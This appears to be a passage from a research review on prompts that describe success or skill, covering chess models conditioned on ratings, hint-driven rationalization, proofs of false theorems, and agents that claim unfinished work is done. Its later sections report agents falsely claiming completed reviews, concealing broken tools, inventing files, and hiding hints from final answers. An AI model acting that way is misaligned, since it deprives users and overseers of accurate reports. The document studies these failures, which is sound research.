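By the Elo formula, adding the vector raised the model's strength by about 23 points from the normal start and 230 points after random moves. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill. The model had apparently been imitating weak players after these openings, and raising its estimate of their skill let it use ability it already had. It gained little from the normal start, perhaps because the average player in its training data was already stronger than the model. From the normal start, subtracting the vector lowered its strength by about 490 points, so here too lowering performance was much easier than raising it.

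This is strong evidence that a model's estimate of the players' strength can change the quality of its moves. But Karvonen changed that estimate from inside the model, and a rating in a prompt may influence it much less.

### Stated ratings that changed little

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* tested chess prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model trained for chat. One prompt described the model as a chess tutor and asked for moves at "a 2000 elo level". Deleting the sentence about the rating hardly changed the rate of illegal moves or the quality of the legal ones. Seemingly trivial changes had much larger effects. Illegal moves became more common when the prompt included examples of correctly written moves, and less common when it repeated the task after the list of moves. Among the prompts that nearly always produced text in the form of a move, the share of illegal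 moves ranged from about 5% to more than 25%.

The sentence about the rating was a request rather than a success description, and the model may already have been playing as well as it could. The same model did much better in positions from games between players rated at least 1800 than in games between players rated below 1400. This fits the idea that models estimate the players' strength from their moves, although the positions may also have been easier.

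Feng and colleagues ran a more direct test on ChessGPT, a language model they trained further on chess books, discussions and millions of game records with ratings in the headers. They varied the rating in the prompt and scored the model's next moves by how often such moves had led to wins. Random moves would have scored about 50%.

| Stated rating | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4% |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9% |
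| 1700–2000 | 59.6% |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8% |

Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so ChessGPT played no better as a world-class player than as a beginner. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned an average way of playing and applied it at every rating. Reliable labels in the training data are therefore not enough, because the model also has to learn to use them.

Training puts little pressure on a model to use information about the player if that information rarely changes which move is most likely. Without the player's name in the prompt, the first choice of Badanin's chess model, CHSM8, matched the actual moves of 99 top players 54.7% of the time. Adding the name raised the figure only to 56.2%.

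### Ratings as trained labels

Some chess models have a separate input for ratings, which makes them harder to overlook. Zhang and colleagues trained Allie on 91 million games and placed both players' ratings at the start of each one. They represented a rating k as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for a very weak player and one for a very strong player:

label for k = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

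A rating of 2000, for example, is represented as 40% weak and 60% strong. The model can therefore learn what a difference in rating means from all its games, even if few players had a particular rating.

In thousands of online games against people, Zhang and colleagues set Allie's rating to match its opponent's. Without looking ahead, Allie played at about 1134 Elo against opponents rated 1100 and was fairly evenly matched with opponents rated up to about 2100. Against opponents rated 2500, it reached only 2136. A version that was always given a rating of 2500 and chose its most probable move reached 2260 against the same group.

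Zhang and colleagues closed this gap by adding search, in which the program explores possible continuations before choosing a move. They gave Allie more search in positions where a person would think for longer, and it then played at 2528 Elo against opponents rated 2500. The label could make Allie play like a stronger person only up to a point, beyond which it needed some of the calculation that strong players rely on.

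A trained label can also consist of ordinary words. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) connected a language model to a strong chess network and trained the combination on Lichess games, using prompts that often included the players' ratings. As the rating in the prompt increased, the probabilities of different moves changed fairly smoothly. But the training games contained no ratings below 600, and when a prompt stated a rating far below the usual range, the model partly returned to stronger moves. They attribute this to the original chess network, which they had left unchanged.

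### What a low rating leaves in place

A model that plays badly when given a low rating might have less chess knowledge available, or it might use the same knowledge differently. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Playing Dumb* using Maia-2, a model that predicts human moves from the position and the players' ratings. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at some higher setting and at every setting above that.

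In these positions, Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4% of the time when the stated rating was in the lowest band and 89.4% of the time when it was 1800 to 1999. The model's weights and the positions were the same, so the stated rating caused the difference. Jiao and colleagues had chosen positions where the rating changes the move, so the difference does not measure the rating's average effect.

They then trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board from Maia-2's internal activity, such as whether a piece was under threat. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. A classifier trained at one setting also worked well at the others. So Maia-2 still represented the threats that it did not respond to when playing as a weak player.

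Jiao and colleagues also tried to recover the better moves without changing the rating. In one experiment, they amplified internal features associated with the relevant facts. In another, they retrained only the model's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move.

| Rating setting | Unchanged | Features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
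| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying randomly chosen features raised accuracy in the lowest band to only 16.3%, so the choice of features mattered. Retraining the last layer could in principle have taught the model new chess, but that layer can only combine information from the earlier layers. When the researchers retrained it using only the highest rating setting, the model still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so the information needed for the better moves was evidently present at low ratings too.

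Jiao and colleagues tested facts about the current position, not plans over several moves, and they do not claim that language models work the same way. But their result shows that a model given a description of weakness can perform badly without losing the relevant knowledge. Poor answers from a model prompted to act as a beginner are therefore weak evidence about what it knows.

### When a stated rating changes the moves

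How CHSM8 responded to a description depended heavily on what it had learned to associate with that description. Badanin trained it to follow written descriptions of playing style, such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". A prompt to castle on the queen's side and attack with pawns raised the share of games in which it castled there from 13% to 94%. But asking it to play like someone rated 800, or to play badly on purpose, did not significantly change its strength, because no description in its training data had accompanied weak play.

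Prompts that described specific bad habits did weaken CHSM8's play. The model played at 1794 Elo without a prompt, but at 1605 when Badanin told it to move instantly and ignore every threat, and at 1637 when told to bring out its queen early and push random pawns. It had learned what these habits look like on the board but not what low-rated play looks like.

A stated rating therefore changes a model's moves when the model has learned to connect ratings with different standards of play and the stated level is within its ability. The game so far must also be consistent with the rating, unless training has given the rating enough influence to outweigh the earlier moves. Allie and Maia-2 meet these conditions over a wide range of ratings. ChessGPT's training data included ratings, but the model did not learn to use them, and CHSM8 was trained without descriptions of weak play.

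It is still unclear whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct uses the ratings in the header. Carlini thought they mattered little but did not test this, and Acher never tried a header with weak players. If most of the games that people post online are good, as Carlini supposes, the model may play well by default, and a grandmaster's rating may improve its play only slightly. A header with two players rated 1000 would be a better test.

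Even a model that follows descriptions well can imitate the look of strong play while playing worse. Badanin trained a second version of CHSM8 to follow descriptions more closely and told it to "attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material for the initiative". Great attacking players are famous for such games, but the model gave up pieces without the calculation that makes a sacrifice work, and its rating fell from 1797 to 1647.

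## Prompts that state the answer is correct

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, searched for better prompts automatically by having language models propose them and keeping those that scored best. For reasoning problems, the winning phrase followed a request ("Let's work this out in a step by step way") with a mention of success ("to be sure we have the right answer").

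The first half of the prompt asks the model to work in steps, which is a cause of success, while the second half mentions the outcome. The second half does not state that the answer is right, so it is weaker than a prompt that fully stipulates the outcome. A model might read it as a request to check its work.

### What the second half adds

Zhou and colleagues compared the phrase with others on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. They used text-davinci-002, an early post-trained version of GPT-3, and put each phrase at the start of its answer.

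| Start of the answer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 17.7% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| The phrase found by the search | 82.0% |

On GSM8K, a set of harder school maths problems, the model got 10.4% right with nothing added, 40.7% with "Let's think step by step" and 43.0% with the new phrase. The new phrase did better than "Let's think step by step" on six of 12 sets of problems.

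Nearly all of the improvement over a bare question therefore came without any mention of the right answer. The remaining gain of two or three points could be due to the second half, but the two phrases also differ in their other words, and small changes in wording can have larger effects. Adding "like a detective" to the old phrase lowered the score by 8.4 points. To isolate the second half, Zhou and colleagues would have had to delete it from the new phrase, try it alone, and replace it with an ending of similar length that does not mention success, but they ran none of these tests.

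The search method also leaves the question open. The researchers collected solutions that the model had written after "Let's think step by step", discarded those with wrong answers, and looked for the phrase that made the rest most probable. Because the search never compared right solutions with wrong ones, it could have picked a phrase that made every careful-looking solution more probable. Searching can also produce gains of this size with other prompts. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) used a different search and a slightly later model, and found prompts that beat "Let's think step by step" by 6.3 points on MultiArith and 3.1 on GSM8K.

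Asking a model to reason step by step can produce signs of success, such as confidence, as well as success. According to *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), models are more confident in their answers when they reason first, and the increase is larger when the answer is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested instructions on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Two of the instructions differed mainly in whether they asked for accuracy. With "as concisely as possible", 66% of answers were true. With "as concisely and accurately as possible", 68% were true, a difference of about 14 questions out of 717, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 39% to 40%. When another instruction asked for answers that were "both correct and helpful", only 61% were true. Instructions that let the model decline to answer raised the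 share of true answers to as much as 95%, but mostly because "no comment" counts as true. Under the instructions that produced the highest share of true answers, only 17% of answers were also informative.

### Encouraging phrases

People also add encouragement that doesn't describe the answer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) combined openings such as "You are highly intelligent", plain instructions such as "Solve the following math problem", and endings such as "This will be fun!" into 60 system messages, including an empty one. They tested each message on three models with up to 100 GSM8K questions, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The table shows the results for 100 questions.

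| Model | Direct answer, no message | Direct answer, average message | Step by step, no message | Step by step, average message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 10.5% | 35% | 40.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7% | 7.1% | 47% | 45.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 18% | 16.3% | 63% | 66.2% |

Without a system message, reasoning step by step raised scores by 26 to 45 points. The average system message changed scores by about five points at most, sometimes lowering them. Battle and Gollapudi conclude that "the only real trend may be no trend".

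Even Mistral's gain probably had little to do with encouragement. When it reasoned step by step, it scored 42% after "You are highly intelligent" and 43% after "This will be fun!", but also 41% after the plain instruction to solve the problem. Most of the improvement over 35% seems to come from having a system message at all.

The same researchers let the models search for their own prompts, and one of the resulting prompts did stipulate a successful outcome. Llama 2 70B produced a system message that asked for a *Star Trek*-style course through turbulence, and its answers had to begin with a captain's log that reported "We have successfully plotted a course through the turbulence". With this prompt, the model got 66% of the 50 questions used in the search right. On 50 other questions it got 52%, compared with 60% when it had no system message. That difference is only four questions, but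 it gives no reason to think that reporting success helped with the maths. The best handwritten message also scored lower on new questions, with 68% on the questions used to select it and 44% on the others.

### Supplying the right answer

Few studies have tested the effect of stating that an answer is correct separately from other changes to the prompt, and none published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so for reasoning or factual questions. The closest is *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), which gave models the right answer itself and measured whether their reasoning improved.

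Having the right answer generally did not improve the models' performance. On PRMBench, a test of judging the steps in a solution, the only statistically significant gain was negligible, and GPT-5.4 nano's score on one part fell from 0.77 to 0.72. On GSM8K, having the right answer lowered the measured quality of the reasoning for all four models.

Seeing the correct answer did raise all four models' scores on CosmosQA, a reading test, but the scoring method there compared their reasoning with the correct option. Models that had seen this option wrote reasoning that conformed to it, so their scores may have risen simply because the text resembled the right answer more closely.

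### Reasoning towards a wrong answer

When the answer in the prompt is wrong, the signs of success are easier to separate from its causes, because an argument for a wrong answer may look like good reasoning but cannot have led to the truth. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to reasoning questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that the models still wrote detailed reasoning, but in support of the wrong answers.

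Recent models that reason at length before they answer do this too. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 of them 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Without hints, they answered 68% to 91% correctly. Young then picked a random wrong answer to each question and used several kinds of hint to present it as correct. The first column below comes from Young's counts of runs in which a model switched to the suggested answer. The second shows how often the reasoning in those runs acknowledged the hint, as judged by another model.

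| What the prompt said about the wrong answer | Switched to it | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| An answer key obtained without permission gives it as correct | 54% | 79% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 47% | 78% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 34% | 54% |
| A tag in the question labels it as the answer key | 26% | 70% |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 11% | 36% |

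Young ranks the professor's hint as more influential than the grader's, but according to the counts, the grader's hint had more influence. When Young moved the same wrong answer to the top of the list without any claim about it, about 3% of runs switched to it. The claims therefore caused most of the switches.

By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning and none of the answers. A user who sees only the answer may see what looks like an independent argument for a claim that came from the prompt.

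In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and were able to follow the process inside the model. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the model worked backwards and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found that such behaviour can be predicted before a model writes anything. A classifier given the model's internal activity at that point identified reasoning towards a hint as well as another model that read the whole argument.

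A false claim in a prompt can also change the answer by changing the written reasoning that leads to it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that reason about images and found that pressure often swayed their reasoning as well as their answers. When the experimenters replaced that reasoning with what the same model had written without pressure, most of the affected answers on one reasoning-heavy task became correct again.

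Better reasoning may also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that reasoning models gave in to users less often than ordinary chat models. When they did give in, they usually offered structured arguments first, whereas chat models tended to agree at once.

### Proofs of false theorems

A request to prove a statement presupposes that the statement is true. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked ten models to prove 504 false statements. To create these, they had a model alter problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined the results. One original problem was to find every function with a certain property. The altered version was to prove that a nonzero function has this property, although none does.

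A false statement has no proof, so a model that tries to prove one can produce only something that looks like a proof. GPT-5 produced such proofs for 29.0% of the false statements, the lowest rate of any model tested, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.2%. A model judge classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels for 95% of a sample of 250.

GPT-5 wrote false proofs for 21.5% of the altered statements when it could prove the original theorem and 47.7% when it could not, excluding problems with a numerical answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, being able to prove the original made almost no difference. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to write fewer false proofs, though DeepSeek-V3.1 was a clear exception.

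*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) found the opposite on difficult arithmetic problems, where stronger models adopted wrong hints more often. GPT-3.5 never adopted the hint on these problems, but did so 24% to 32% of the time on easier ones. The paper's explanation is that connecting correct steps to a wrong answer takes skill, which GPT-3.5 lacked on the harder problems. The two results are compatible because noticing that a claim is false and arguing for it convincingly both take ability. Which effect is larger may depend on the task.

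### Trust in the user

These experiments most closely match the worry that describing success produces only the appearance of success. The prompt presents an answer as correct when it is wrong according to the answer key, and the model often writes what would normally accompany a correct answer. But a model may also switch to that answer because it treats the prompt as reliable, which can be reasonable when the source is an expert.

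Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60%, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. A professor who is right 90% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, says B. The probability that B is right then rises to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 / 3) = 87%

so the model should switch. If it had been 98% sure of A and had divided the rest equally, B would rise to only about 15%, and it should stay with A. Trust would therefore explain why GPT-5 accepted more false statements when it could not prove the original theorem. The model goes wrong in such cases because the experimenter always chose a false answer, which broke the usual link between what professors say and what is true.

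Trust doesn't fully explain Young's results. With the grader hint, a model can tell which answer will earn a mark and could act on that without believing the answer. The hint about an earlier conversation doesn't appeal to the user's knowledge, and it had much less influence than the professor hint. *Pigeonholing* (2026) uses a related design, placing a common wrong answer either in the user's message as a belief or in the conversation as the model's own reply. Another useful test would be to tell the model that a coin toss had selected the suggested answer. A model that acted only on trust should then ignore the suggestion.

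Trusting the professor may justify switching answers, but it does not justify inventing a derivation. The model could say that it is relying on the professor and cannot derive the answer itself. If it instead works backwards from the answer and presents the result as a real calculation, it claims to have evidence that it lacks.

The prompts in these experiments also differ from most success descriptions because they name a specific answer. A description such as "The following answer is correct" gives the model no particular answer to reason towards. It could still make the model sound more certain or change the kind of writer it imitates, but tests that name a wrong answer can't measure those effects.

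### Correct code after buggy examples

In programming, researchers can measure success by running the code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a model OpenAI trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests. In one experiment, the researchers placed three solved examples before each of 158 problems. The example solutions either were correct or contained subtle bugs, such as counting one step too many. Some prompts also included the comment "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

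Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, and the comment helped only a little. Larger models wrote more correct code, but the gap between the two kinds of prompt grew with size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes this to imitation, because buggy code in the training data is usually followed by more buggy code. The simulator account predicts the same effect, and Carlini's chess puzzles with absurd histories produced a similar one. A comment that mentions bugs may also be further evidence that the file contains them.

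The Codex paper argues that confusion from the buggy examples is unlikely to explain much of the result, because the training data contained plenty of poor code and the bugs were common ones. But the comment was a request, and Codex had not been trained to follow instructions. Later post-trained models might follow it more reliably, so the result is better evidence about models that only continue text.

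### Labels with a learned meaning

The Codex paper suggests that developers could label training data by quality and then prompt the model with the "high quality" label. Such a label would be reliably connected to the text that follows it, unlike a user's assurance that some code is correct. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this with small models of 124 million parameters. They used a program to score each sentence or line of the training data, and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it according to the score. They then prompted the trained models with the "good" label.

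The "good" label worked well against offensive language. A classifier gave text from the model prompted with it an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from an ordinary model. Labels introduced only late in training worked less well, which suggests that a model needs a lot of training with a label to learn what it means.

For code, "good" meant that a line followed PEP 8, the Python style guide. The label reduced violations of the guide, but the model solved fewer HumanEval problems than one trained without labels. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of the work, specifies that the model was prompted with the "good" label during this test. The experiment doesn't show why correctness fell, but there was no reason to expect it to rise, since the labels indicated only whether each line followed the style guide.

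For the label "good" to mean correct, developers would have to assign it based on the results of running the programs, much as chess ratings are based on the results of games.

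## Agents that treat their own output as evidence of success

When a coding agent writes in its transcript that the tests pass, it gives itself a description of success, which it may later rely on without having checked that it is true.

### The trader who always expects a profit

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that even a model that predicts its training data perfectly can wrongly treat its own output as evidence about facts it never observed. They call this error an auto-suggestive delusion.

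*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert stock trader who has private information about whether a stock will rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so every trade makes a profit. A model then learns from records that show the trades and the profits but leave out the private information.

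If rises and falls are equally common, the model learns that the expert buys half the time and always profits. Both are true of the expert. When the model trades for itself, it can only buy or sell at random, and half of its trades lose money. But it expects a profit from whichever trade it makes, because in the records a purchase meant that the stock was about to rise:

P(profit | buy) = P(rise | buy) × 1 + P(fall | buy) × 0 = 1

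P(profit | do(buy)) = P(rise) × 1 + P(fall) × 0 = 1/2

The upper line is correct for the expert and the lower line for the model. Ortega and colleagues recommend that a model treat its own actions as interventions and everything it observes as ordinary evidence. In this example, that gives the same result as Oesterheld's correction for evidential agents.

The error can grow over several steps. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator who doesn't know plays the third machine and loses. The loss should lower the imitator's estimate of the probability that the third machine is the best from 20% to 8%. But if the imitator treats its own choice as the expert's, the estimate rises to 33% despite the loss, because an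 expert is six times as likely to choose the third machine if it is the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds by imitators that treated their own choices as evidence. The first machine was the best, but only one run settled on it. Another run played the third machine 19 times, and the other kept returning to the second. When the imitators treated their choices as interventions instead, all three runs settled on the first machine.

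### An agent that writes "the tests pass"

A programmer who writes "the tests pass" has usually run them, often in a window not shown in the written record. Suppose that 40% of patches work, and that in the training data programmers wrote this sentence about 95% of working patches and 5% of broken ones. A patch that a programmer described this way works with probability 0.38 / 0.41, or 93%. If an agent writes the sentence without running the tests, the probability is still 40%. An agent that relies on the 93% will skip the tests that could have found a bug.

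The patch already works or fails, and nothing the agent writes about it will change that. The agent is therefore much like the patient who stays at home to look healthy, except that the patient wants good news, while a purely predictive agent only misreads the evidence.

The error requires a hidden common cause, a fact that influenced both the expert's words and the outcome but is missing from what the model sees. Here that fact is whether the patch works, which the programmer learned from the test run. If the test output appears in both the training records and the agent's own transcript, it shows whether the patch works, and the sentence adds no information. According to Ortega and colleagues, a model can safely condition on its own acts when no such fact is missing, and the harm is small when other observations reveal most of it. Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger model or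 more data of the same kind would not help, because the mistake comes from information missing from the data.

It is less clear how much this explains about the false statements of real language models. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". It then reads the name in its own answer and continues as if Maxwell were the author. The theory could explain why the model sticks to its guess, but not why it guessed instead of admitting it didn't know.

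Some evidence suggests that models stick to their mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often answered wrongly and then defended with false claims. In separate tests, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had overcommitted to their first answers, as the theory would predict, but they often had the knowledge to see that their later claims were false, so missing knowledge does not obviously explain those claims. The models may have imitated people, who tend to defend an answer once they have given it.

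### Opening moves for a weaker player

A model can also be wrong about its own future choices. Douglas and colleagues use the term "predictor-policy incoherence" for cases where the model chooses its present step as if a less able agent would choose the later ones.

Their example is a three-round card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, regardless of the later choices. A player who opens with a diamond and later chooses a heart loses.

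Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who open with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they need two more diamonds by luck. Those who open with a heart win half the time. Among the winners, the share who opened with a diamond is

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

A model conditioned on winning will therefore open with a diamond only a third of the time. Yet it would always win after doing so, because every winner who opened with a diamond went on to play two more. It usually avoids the diamond because the players it learned from often failed to play the other two. Similarly, a coding agent might choose a quick patch over a thorough redesign because most programmers who began such redesigns abandoned them.

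In this game, prompting with an expert persona could work much better than stipulating the outcome. Suppose one player in 100 knows the best strategy. Conditioning on a win raises the share of diamond openings only from 33% to 35%, because luck still accounts for most wins. If a prompt led the model to imitate the one skilled player, the share would be 100%. Douglas and colleagues similarly expect problems on tasks where a prompt cannot make the model simulate competent agents specifically.

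### Retraining on successful play

The model can also improve by learning from its own games. A policy π gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. Douglas and colleagues define an operator G that turns one policy into another:

G(π)(a | s) = P(a | s, success), when π chooses the actions

This applies the formula for conditioning on success at every step. Developers can apply the formula repeatedly by retraining the model on the games it wins.

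After one application, the model wins every game that it opens with a diamond and half of those that it opens with a heart. Each further application therefore doubles the odds of a diamond:

| Times G is applied | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 1/2 | 38% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 83% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 90% |

The first application makes the model's opening worse, but the model wins more often because it plays better afterwards. By the ninth application, the model opens with a diamond more than 99% of the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy in any game of limited length that ends in success or failure, as long as the original policy sometimes tries every action in every situation. If nobody in the records had ever opened with a diamond, the model could not learn to do so from its successes.

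They tested both problems on small models. In one experiment, the model had to open a lock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game and the other five varied, but the experts in the training data always knew all 15. In a smaller version with three unknown positions, the model flipped those three switches in turn and then predicted with near certainty that the lock would open, even though it had tried only four of the eight combinations.

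Douglas and colleagues then trained the main model on its own games, labelling a game a failure if the lock had not opened. The gap between the model's expectations and the lock's real behaviour (zero would be a perfect match) fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining had largely corrected the model's expectations of success but had not given it the missing part of the code.

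The other experiment used noughts and crosses. A small Decision Transformer learned from all 255,168 possible games, then played against an opponent that moved at random, with or without a win stated in its input. A win counted as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Training | Moving first, no stated result | Moving first, stated win | Moving second, no stated result | Moving second, stated win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
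| All possible games | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Retrained once on its own games | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Retrained twice | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The stated win is an outcome stipulation, and it improved the model's play before any retraining. It was a reliable signal because in training it had appeared only with games that were actually won. Retraining improved play further, mostly in the first round. But the measured incoherence did not fall steadily, and the theory implies only that it will eventually vanish. Douglas and colleagues have not tested these effects on full-scale language models.

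### Checked outcomes and approval

Retraining works in these games because the rules determine who has won. If the model's own output had determined whether the lock counted as open, each false announcement that it was open would have become another example of success. Ortega and colleagues similarly warn that training a model on text it generated would only confirm its errors.

Developers can train language models by rewarding a checked outcome, such as a program that passes its tests, or the approval of a person or another model. Approval depends partly on what the judge can see. Suppose an agent can finish a task and report this, stop early and claim to have finished, or stop early and admit it. A judge who reads only the report approves 90% of reports that claim completion, whether true or false, and 30% of admissions. The table shows what happens if developers repeatedly retrain the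 agent on the approved reports.

| Rounds of retraining | Finishes | Falsely claims to have finished | Admits stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Many | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The agent finishes more tasks, but its false claims of success grow at the same rate because the judge cannot tell them from true ones. If the agent could finish every task, a judge who checked the work and rewarded only finished tasks would eliminate the false claims after one round. If the agent could not finish a task, this judge would reward neither a false claim nor an admission of failure. Rewarding checked outcomes therefore favours behaviour that causes success, but it does not by itself train an agent to report failure.

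*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) reviews evidence that real training can reward models for appearing successful. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Other research that year found that an assertive tone can make answers seem more factual. OpenAI traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company reduced these claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

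Language models used as judges can make the same mistake. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The best judge scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to recognise telltale wording, scored about 0.83. If developers rewarded agents for satisfying the model judges, they would be rewarding confident closing messages.

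Showing a judge more of the agent's work should help, but only if the judge uses it. Advani's judges had access to the whole conversation, and the best of them did no better even when given a full specification of the task. Developers can also give feedback on each step instead of a single score at the end, so that a good final result doesn't reinforce every false statement the agent made along the way.

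Smyth and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the judge makes no mistakes. If the agent can finish every training task, finishing the work and claiming to have finished always occur together. The agent could learn to produce the claim rather than to finish the work, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks. They did not test whether either explanation accounts for the behaviour they measured.

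### How often agents claim unfinished work is done

Smyth and colleagues measured this behaviour by asking agents to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. They tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and compared each agent's report with the record of what it had read. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

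By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. The three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, even though OpenAI released them after its work on o3's false claims.

The false claims also concealed worse reviews. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that something might be missing. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents led them to open more files, but it did not make reports on the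 reviews that were still incomplete more honest.

Advani measured false success in simulated conversations with customers, where a database shows whether the agent made a booking or issued a refund. The agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of its failures on telephone support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents may make fewer false claims when the user can check them, though the telephone tasks also differed in other ways.

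The rate varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons before it answers. In the false successes Advani inspected, the Qwen model gave reasons why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. In a second test, which used everyday apps, agents reported "success" in 75.8% of the failures where they gave an explicit status. That figure covers only two kinds of agent, because Advani excluded those that always reported success.

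Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents tasks they could not complete because their tools were broken or the requested files did not exist. When agents could not open a file they needed, they failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average across 11 models. When asked to download and analyse a file that did not exist, they invented one and presented it as real in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never did this, though it often concealed failures on other tasks.

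Agents also make promises they cannot keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four open models, and their typical failures included offering to send a reminder the next day without a tool for sending one. Even when the models had a tool for saving a user's preferences, in 10.4% of their replies they claimed to have saved one when they had not used the tool.

### How agents rate their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured confidence separately from claims of completion. They had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each patch then reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

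| Model | Average estimate | Patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with GPT-5.1, whose confidence exceeded its success rate on all five sets of tasks tested.

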